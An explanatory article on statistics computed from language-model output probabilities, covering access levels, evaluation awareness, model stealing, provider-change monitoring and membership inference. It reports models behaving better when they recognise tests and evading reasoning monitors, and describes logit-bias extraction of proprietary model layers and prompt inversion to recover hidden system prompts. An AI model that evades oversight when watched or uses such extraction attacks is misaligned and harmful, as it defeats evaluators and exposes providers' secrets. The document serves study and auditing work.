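# Output-level statistics of AI models, between behavioural testing and reading internals

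## What lies between testing a model and reading its internals?

Output-level statistics are numbers that researchers compute from the probabilities a language model assigns to text, or from how those probabilities shift when someone changes the model's weights or training data. They lie between two better-known ways of examining an AI system, behavioural testing and mechanistic analysis. In a behavioural test, an examiner gives the model questions or tasks and grades only the text or actions it produces. In mechanistic analysis, or interpretability, researchers try to decode the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Output-level statistics use the model's probabilities as well as its text, but don't involve interpreting its activations.

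Developers design a model's training process but not the skills it produces, and the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) carry no labels. Researchers therefore have to infer from evidence whether a model is deceptive or has a concealed skill, because they can't look up the relevant part. Output probabilities are plentiful evidence and easy to collect. Researchers use them to study whether a text was in the training data, which training examples caused a behaviour, what a round of further training taught a model, and how often a model would do something that no test has yet caught.

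### From a prompt to a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. Given a prompt, the network computes one raw score for every token in that vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

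p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. In many systems, the program also divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and at temperature zero the program takes the token with the highest logit.

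Sampling a single token discards nearly everything the network has just computed. Suppose two models are asked, "Would you use a password you found in order to finish a task?", and told to answer in one word. Model A gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001 and "No" 0.999. Model B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, both answer "No" every time. With ordinary sampling, five answers in a row will all be "No" 99.5% of the time for A and 33% of the time for B, so a test with five samples per model will show no difference between them about a third of the time. Twenty samples from B will nearly always include a "Yes", but it takes about 3,000 samples from A to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Someone who can read the probabilities can get these figures with one query to each model.

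The logits show why the difference might matter. The logit for "No" exceeds the logit for "Yes" by about 6.9 in model A and about 1.4 in model B. A change in the prompt's wording or the model's weights that narrows this gap by 1.4 would bring B to even odds but leave A with a 0.4% chance of "Yes". However, the 0.2 is only the probability that B says "Yes"; B might say it one time in five and never do anything with a password. A real vocabulary also has several ways to agree ("yes", "Yeah", "Sure"), so the examiner has to find them and add up their probabilities.

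### Loss, perplexity and gradient

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of a token or text is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next, so it is low when the model gave that token a high probability. If that token is "Yes", the loss is 6.9 for model A and 1.6 for model B. If it is "No", the losses are 0.001 and 0.22.

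Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given four tokens equal probability at each step.

An examiner can supply any text and measure the model's loss on it, without the model having to write anything. This works even for texts the model would almost never produce itself, whereas a behavioural test can only grade what the model produces.

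For a given text, the gradient lists how fast the loss would change with a slight change in each weight. Training consists of many small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If a step is small enough, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's rate times the change in that weight. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, to give it a skill, a style or (in research) a flaw.

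Calculating a gradient starts at the output. The rate of change of the loss with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus one if the token is the one that came next. For the word "Yes", this is −0.999 in model A and −0.8 in model B. The chain rule is then applied backwards through the network, layer by layer, to get the gradient for every weight. This computation passes through all the activations, but no one has to interpret them.

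### Levels of access

How much of this an examiner can compute depends on what the developer hands over. A common reference for the vocabulary is Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who distinguished black-box access, where an auditor can only send queries and observe outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. They added a third kind, outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built the system, training data included. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what evidence AI audits need, divides the matter more finely and treats access to log-probabilities and access to weights as separate forms. For the methods that concern us here, five levels are useful:

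1. Sampled text. Behavioural tests need nothing more. An examiner can also estimate a probability at this level by asking many times and counting.
2. Log-probabilities. With these, an examiner can study the distribution over next tokens directly, measure the loss on any chosen text and estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to turn up in samples. Commercial providers often restrict them.
3. A reference model, or the right to fine-tune. A low loss on a news article may mean that the model trained on it, or only that the article is easy to predict, and the loss of a second model helps to separate the two. Membership inference (deciding from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data) often relies on such a baseline. So do comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning.
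4. Weights and gradients. Most methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, belong here, and they need the training data as well. So do attempts to map a model's skills from gradients, and experiments that disturb the weights slightly to see what the model then reveals.
5. Interpreted activations. This is the territory of white-box tools, which read or alter activations in order to interpret them.

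These levels are only loosely ordered. A company may sell fine-tuning but withhold log-probabilities. The fifth level requires no more access than the fourth, because anyone who holds the weights can record the activations, but it adds a claim about what the activations mean.

"Output-level" describes what someone measures, regardless of who has the access to measure it. Gradient methods need the model's weights, so in Casper and colleagues' terms they require white-box access, even though they are not white-box tools. An outside auditor with an ordinary paid account may reach only the first or second level, while the developer can work at all five. Anyone can reach the fourth level with an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, but the training data usually stays private, which rules out much of data attribution.

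### Why neither tests nor activations suffice alone

Recent models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. This makes it much harder to believe that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* reasonably listed as a strength of such audits in 2024.

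*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Anthropic's researchers then took a steering vector that they had linked to recognising evaluations and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The 0% rate was mostly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. The subtraction only partly suppressed this recognition, so the 8% is not a reliable estimate of misaligned behaviour either.

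OpenAI has since measured this tendency in the September 2026 system card (the safety report released with a model) for GPT-6 Astra. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the model write a new one while another language model simulated the tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI advises treating a test that triggers written reasoning about graders or monitors much like a contaminated test, which is one the model had already seen in training.

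OpenAI also checked whether awareness explained Astra's better record. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses any awareness that a model did not write down.

Behavioural tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It also often reasoned that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the raw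 count overstates the danger.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and in some tests more success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a point-by-point commentary on the card, interprets the similar scores as losing ground, assuming that tests grow more misleading over time. That seems right to the extent that the assumption holds, but nobody has a good measure of how much more misleading the tests have become. Reading a model's written reasoning used to be the fallback. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, told readers in September that it has "no good substitute now".

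Looking inside the network would avoid these problems if researchers could read everything they found there. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in the post by Nanda and colleagues.

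Neither team has given up on reading activations. Lindsey wants more monitoring of them because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Tools that translate activations into plain text are improving, and Anthropic already runs monitors that rely on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

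Like behavioural tests, output-level statistics depend on the prompt. If a prompt looks like a test, the probability of misconduct may be low for the same reason that the sampled answers show none. The statistics also can't settle everything about a model's internals, since two models with identical outputs can still differ inside. But they can detect a one-in-a-thousand tendency that a short test would miss, and they can be computed for texts that the model would not produce in any test. With access to the weights, an examiner can also use them to investigate how small a change would make a behaviour appear.

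### Models with known flaws

To find out whether such a method works, researchers need cases where they already know what it should find. They don't know this for ordinary models, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a secret goal or a habit of lying about one subject. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice play a similar part. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic's alignment researchers assembled a varied set of dishonest model organisms and used it to compare techniques for detecting lies and eliciting honest answers. The usual worry is that a flaw added on purpose through brief fine-tuning may be easier to detect than one that developed over the whole course of training. A method that fails on model organisms is probably not worth much, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested on other models.

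Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, is a less artificial test case. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious advice on questions unrelated to programming. The researchers knew what the fine-tuning data contained, but the harmful behaviour appeared in areas they had no particular reason to test.

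## What do next-token probabilities reveal about the model behind them?

A language model's output probabilities depend on how its developer built it as well as on what it learned. The clearest example is the model's width, the number of entries in the hidden vector that the network computes for a prompt just before its last step. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get the logits:

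logits = W · h

Here h is the hidden vector, with d entries. The matrix W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of h. Multiplying W by h scales each column of W by the matching entry of h and adds up the results. A different prompt changes only the scaling, so every logit vector is a mixture of the same d columns. All logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions, even though each has V entries. If d were two and the vocabulary had three tokens, all logit vectors would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and anyone who knew the plane could work out the third logit from the other two.

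Suppose that V is 50,000 and d is 1,000. An examiner sends 2,000 different prompts and stacks the resulting logit vectors into a table, one per row. Once the examiner has 1,000 independent vectors, every further one is a weighted sum of them, whereas 2,000 random vectors with 50,000 entries would all be independent. The examiner can detect this limit with singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds perpendicular directions in the table and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the rows extend along it. The first 1,000 singular values are sizeable. The rest would be zero in exact arithmetic and are tiny in practice because computers round numbers, so the width is the number of singular values before the drop. With only 800 prompts, all 800 values would be sizeable, and the examiner would learn only that the width is at least 800.

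Log-probabilities are almost as useful as logits. For any one prompt, the two differ by the same amount for every token (the logarithm of the softmax denominator), and subtracting each vector's average removes this difference.

### How two teams measured closed models in 2024

Two teams turned this into an attack on commercial models at about the same time: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their obstacle was that OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs query its models, returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens. But it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which is useful for blocking unwanted words. If an attacker adds the same large bias B to four tokens, they join the model's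 own first choice, R, in the top five. The softmax total cancels when the attacker compares two tokens from the same response, so for each boosted token i:

logit(i) − logit(R) = log p(i) − log p(R) − B

Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 short queries and yields the complete logit vector for one prompt, up to a constant that has no effect. To find only the model's width, d, the attacker needs slightly more than d of the tokens.

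Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models whose widths they knew. It was correct to within one dimension on five of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it gave 757 because the model's logits occupy only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, the team then recovered the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2. Extracting their whole last layers cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that extracting the last layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

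Even a successful extraction recovers the last layer only up to an unknown d-by-d matrix that mixes its columns, and the team saw no obvious way to reach earlier layers. Finlayson and colleagues relied more on guesswork to estimate the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 of its output vectors and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Since developers tend to choose powers of two, they concluded that the width was probably 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had added the extra dimensions.

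OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had hoped that providers would treat the leak as a feature, because it lets customers check which model they are getting and reveals too little to help a competitor copy the model.

### Who exposes log-probabilities in late 2026

Access has since narrowed, particularly for the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide that was current in late November 2026, customers can get log-probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2. Access has been unreliable even where it is allowed. In the spring, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1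 would list five alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 produced a server error when asked for more than one.

Google stopped returning log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models within about a year of announcing them. Dong (2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, promising that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the change was a bug, since the feature still worked in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said the change was working as intended for all 3.x models and gave no reason. In September 2025, Anthropic's guide for developers switching from OpenAI's software listed the log-probability setting as ignored.

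The main exceptions are xAI and companies that host open-weight models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) queried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of these endpoints, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, including those for every xAI model then available and for several open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The responses covered between 5 and 20 tokens.

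Outside examiners can get only sampled text, not log-probabilities, from several of the models that most need examining. Turning reasoning off to get log-probabilities is a poor substitute, because the model then works differently from the way most customers use it for hard tasks. Even if a provider returned log-probabilities for a reasoning model's answer, they would depend on the reasoning the model had just written, which varies from run to run.

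### Structure beyond the next token

The width limits the logits for one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar limit on whole continuations. Each row of their "extended logit matrix" represents a history (the text the model has read so far), and each column represents a possible continuation paired with one candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the candidate's logit after the model has read the history and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A row therefore describes the model's next-token predictions after many possible continuations of the same history.

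The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, and the model's width, d, does not force this matrix to have a low rank. The entries for any one continuation span at most d dimensions, but each further continuation can add up to d more, so this limit on the rank soon exceeds the number of rows.

The team used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from a wiki dataset, with the 50 most likely candidates for the next token after each continuation. For the open model OLMo-7B, the singular values declined gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−0.536. The exponent matters because the error of the best rank-r approximation depends on the sum of the squares of the singular values it leaves out. A fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error if the exponent is above one half, because this sum then stays finite however large the matrix grows, but below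 one half the necessary rank grows with the matrix. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above one half, which barely changed when the team used smaller matrices. OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.374 before any training, so models seem to acquire this structure through training, and it appears early.

Taken alone, 0.536 is weak support for the phrase "low rank". In a very large matrix, the error of a rank-r approximation would shrink in proportion to r^−0.036, so halving it would take a rank more than 200 million times as large. The better evidence is that Golowich and colleagues could generate text with the approximation. They first found weights that made a weighted sum of other prompts' rows close to the row of a target prompt. For each new token, they queried the model with each of the other prompts followed by the text generated so far, summed the logits using the same weights,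 and sampled a token from the result. The model never received the target prompt during generation.

They tried this with OLMo-1B on 50 target prompts, generating five 15-token continuations for each. The resulting token probabilities were closer to the model's own than were those from the same model with a shortened context or from an earlier training checkpoint. This held by a smaller margin when the team scrambled the other prompts into nonsense. When the team fitted the weights using only the logits for the immediate next token, the first generated token was good but the later ones were much worse, which is hard to explain by the width limit alone.

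Golowich and colleagues suggest that someone might use the technique to get harmful requests past filters that screen prompts. They did not test this. Finding the weights also required querying the model with the target prompt itself, which a filter would see. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, which is plausible because the relations between prompts carried over substantially from one model to another.

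These results are weak evidence about a network's mechanism. The team proved that a model with exactly low rank is equivalent to a simple machine with a state of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix, and a further matrix and a softmax turn the state into next-token probabilities. Real models have only approximately low rank, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Even an exact equivalence would cover only the outputs, which the network might compute in a quite different way. The team found similar structure in Mamba, which does not use the transformer design behind most language models, so the structure may come more from language or training than from one architecture. The dimensions also have no labels. Rotating the axes leaves every output unchanged, so the matrix does not show that one axis represents honesty and another grammar.

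Output probabilities also carry information about the prompt. Because the next-token distribution depends on all the preceding text, a second model trained on pairs of prompts and distributions can learn to reconstruct the prompt from the distribution. John Morris and colleagues introduced this technique, prompt inversion, in 2023. An attacker could use it to recover a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text. Collecting complete distributions takes many queries, but Finlayson and colleagues showed that first mapping the space in which a model's logits lie reduces the number per distribution from 25,000 to about 800 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even the top 20 logits can reveal information. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on only those logits predicted many attributes that the query had not asked about, less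 accurately than with more logits but still better than chance, in some cases with as few as 100 training examples.

### Is a provider still serving the same model?

A safety evaluation covers the model the examiner tested, but the provider may have changed it since. Hosts sometimes save money by serving quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely. They also update models in response to jailbreaks, and an insider could tamper with a model. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt three times on the social network X. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

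*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The examiner collects responses to the same prompts from two sources, such as a commercial endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. One version of the test lines up pairs of responses and counts the positions where their tokens differ. If responses from different sources differ more than responses from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the examiner concludes that the models are different. The test requires only sampled text, so it works even when a provider withholds log-probabilities.

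*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors applied the test to three providers and eight model configurations. At one provider, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A second method, LLMmap, gave broadly similar results. It uses handwritten questions to identify which known model an endpoint most resembles. A provider that passes the test could still be cheating on other prompts, since the test covers only the responses the auditors collected.

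With log-probabilities, the same check becomes much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log-probabilities that come with it. The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. So the team repeats the query and works with averages:

1. For each token, average its log-probability over the repeated queries from each source. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
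2. Take the absolute difference between the two sources' averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
3. Shuffle the responses between the two sources many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If this is rare, conclude that the sources differ.

To measure sensitivity, the team made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

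| Method | AUC | Tokens per test (input, output) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28, 20 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000, 9,900 | $332 |
| Text comparison of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | 29,000, 20,000 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate across all kinds of change, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It is also extremely sensitive to some changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the text comparison reliably detected removal only when half were gone. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the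 weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

This is interesting for safety because the letter "x" is unrelated to any of the changes. Fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout the network, which also changes predictions on unrelated text. An examiner can therefore detect that a model has changed without guessing which behaviour to test. Finding out what changed takes a wider comparison of the two versions.

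Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might have expected the most stability. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 was probably a trivial edit to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because the displayed tokens changed but the probabilities did not.

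A dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring query and answer it with the old model, which would be the provider's version of evaluation awareness. Examiners could make the query harder to recognise by varying the prompt. Providers can also obstruct the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each query more expensive.

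### Is one model derived from another?

The space that a model's logits occupy can also identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues took an output vector from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70M and tested which models could have produced it. The vector lay in that checkpoint's space, but not in the space of the checkpoints before and after it or of any other similar model. If a company sold an open-weight model under its own name, against the licence, and disguised it with a hidden prompt, a complete output vector would still lie in the original model's space, because the prompt does not change the last layer. A match is strong evidence of which model produced the vector, since two separately trained models would almost never share a space by accident, but a mismatch proves little because slight fine-tuning can move the space.

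The signature can also narrow down what kind of update a provider has made. If the logits change but the space does not, Finlayson and colleagues infer that the provider edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the network without changing the last layer. If the space also changes, full fine-tuning is more likely. Each comparison requires a complete vector, and mapping the space requires at least d of them, so this method has become difficult to use on commercial models.

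*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama et al., 2025) uses a different fingerprint to compare many models at once. An examiner chooses a fixed list of texts and computes the log-probability that each model gives to each text. These numbers are the model's coordinates on a map, whatever its architecture or vocabulary. A fine-tuned model will usually stay close to its parent, because most of its predictions have hardly changed. But two models trained separately on similar data may also end up close together, so this is weaker evidence of descent than a shared logit space. The method also requires log-probabilities for texts the examiner supplies, which few commercial services provide. OpenAI's API once let users request the prompt back with a log-probability for each token, but the company removed that feature in 2023.

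## Can losses show what a model was trained on?

Membership inference uses a model's loss on a text to judge whether the text was in its training data, because training lowers the loss on the texts in that data. Researchers call those texts members and all others non-members. They call a method for telling the two apart an attack because the early work was about privacy. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, for example, nobody else should be able to find out whose records it used. In safety work, the same methods might show that a model was trained on the questions in a safety test, or that its developer failed to remove dangerous material from the data.

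### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack is to set a loss threshold and count every text below it as training data. This mostly separates easy texts from hard ones. A formulaic weather report may have a loss of 1.5 per token under a model that has never seen it, while a poem from the training data has a loss of 4. Perplexity thresholds therefore produce many false positives, as Wu and Cao (2025) note in their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*.

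Some attacks try to correct for a text's difficulty without using a second model. The zlib attack compares a text's loss with its size after ordinary file compression. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens (the bottom 20%, say), on the theory that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very unlikely tokens. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how predictable each position was.

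A reference model gives a more direct correction. The attacker measures the loss on the same text under this second model, then subtracts the first model's loss. If the weather report has a loss of 1.5 under both models, the difference is zero. If the poem has a loss of 4.0 under the first model and 4.3 under the reference, the difference is 0.3, which suggests that the first model was trained on it. But the reference may be worse at predicting poetry for some other reason. The ideal reference would be the same model trained without the poem.

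LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets closer to this ideal by using many reference models:

1. Train each reference model on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half of the models have seen any given text.
2. Record the text's loss under every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the text and another to the losses from models that didn't.
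3. Measure the text's loss under the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

ratio = p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without the text)

Suppose the losses average 2.90 with the text and 3.00 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. A target loss of 2.88 gives a ratio of about 16 in favour of membership, and a loss of 2.95 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. Since each text has its own pair of curves, easy texts no longer look like members just because their losses are low.

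Researchers usually report two measures of an attack's success. The first is the AUC, which here is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. The second is the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack correctly flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), often 1%. The second measure matters more for an accusation about a single text, because an attack can have a fairly high AUC and still be unable to identify any text with confidence.

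Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether LiRA works on language models when compute is not a constraint. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to about 1 billion weights, on random halves of pools containing up to 100 million web texts. Most attacks used 128 reference models, because doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, they trained the models on each text once, using about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio.

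LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 at 85 million weights, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about a billion. The AUC showed no clear trend with size, and the team could not fully explain why. Repetition had a more consistent effect. When a 44-million-weight model trained twice on half of the texts instead of once on all of them, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

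These figures are close to a best case for the attacker, who knew the training recipe, had the pool of texts and could train 128 copies of the model. Nobody outside a large AI company could do this for a frontier model. A high score also doesn't mean the model can reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores under a 140-million-weight model, 713 were in its training data. An attacker would have to prompt the model more than 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of getting the continuation of even the most exposed of these.

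### Why earlier attacks seemed to work

Before this, several attacks that needed much less compute had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large models, largely because of flaws in the benchmarks. The popular WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Anyone can tell the two groups apart by looking for dates, without using a language model.

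Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" attacks that never query the model. On WikiMIA, a rule based on the latest date in each text identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks examined, sometimes narrowly. Even a one-month gap between members and non-members produced detectable differences. Papers on arXiv from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from that month's computer-vision conference submissions.

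This does not prove that the attacks were detecting dates. It does mean that nobody could tell whether they were detecting anything else.

*CheckMIABench* (2026), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, fixes the problem by choosing a checkpoint during training and treating the texts seen just before it as members and those seen just after it as non-members. Developers normally shuffle training data, so both groups come from the same distribution. The team applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with published data and checkpoints. Blind classifiers scored AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505, so the text alone did not distinguish members from non-members. Six published attacks, tested on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, scored 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. The team left out LiRA because of the compute it requires.

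Attacks do better on some kinds of data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of fully open models with up to 32 billion weights. Two attacks, including the old zlib attack, reached the best average AUC of 0.68. Much of this success came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other data. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUCs of attacks that need no labelled examples changed by as much as 0.42.

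### Single documents and collections

Even careful matching after the fact leaves room for doubt, because the texts a model trained on might still be slightly easier than the others. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a randomised experiment. The Allen Institute for AI had published the exact order of the data for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before fine-tuning. The team sorted its own documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. It then repeated this stage of training, replacing about 0.2% of the original data with the chosen documents. The institute's model had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it was an almost perfect reference.

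The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never seen before and then saw once. With difficulty matched, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.519, and the best attack without a reference model reached 0.566. Reference models helped to different degrees. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

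| Reference model | AUC, single documents | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Identical run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Single documents remained hard to identify even with the best reference. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack detected only 3.8% of members, the documents used in training. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. Adjusting for the noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Some documents were easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the attack detected 52% of the short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. For arXiv papers, the detection rate rose from 6% when the training data contained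 one copy to 41% with four copies and 79% with eight, although the estimates for four and eight copies each rest on only about 100 pairs.

Collections are easier because random variation between documents averages out, but systematic differences remain. ArXiv papers that neither model had seen still gained 0.042 per token in log-probability because the altered model had trained on other arXiv papers. Being in the training data added only another 0.023. When the team compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Before large language models became common, Rezaei and Liu (2022) warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* of a similar problem, that attacks frequently flag the near neighbours of a training example, so a defendant in court could discredit the attacks.

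### Can membership inference prove anything?

Authors and publishers would like to use these attacks in lawsuits. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the attacks can't provide proof, because nobody knows their false-positive rate. To prove that a developer used an article, its publisher would have to show that the same training process without the article would rarely have produced such a low loss. That would require retraining the model without the article, perhaps many times. Outsiders don't have the training data or know the exact procedure, and retraining would be too expensive anyway.

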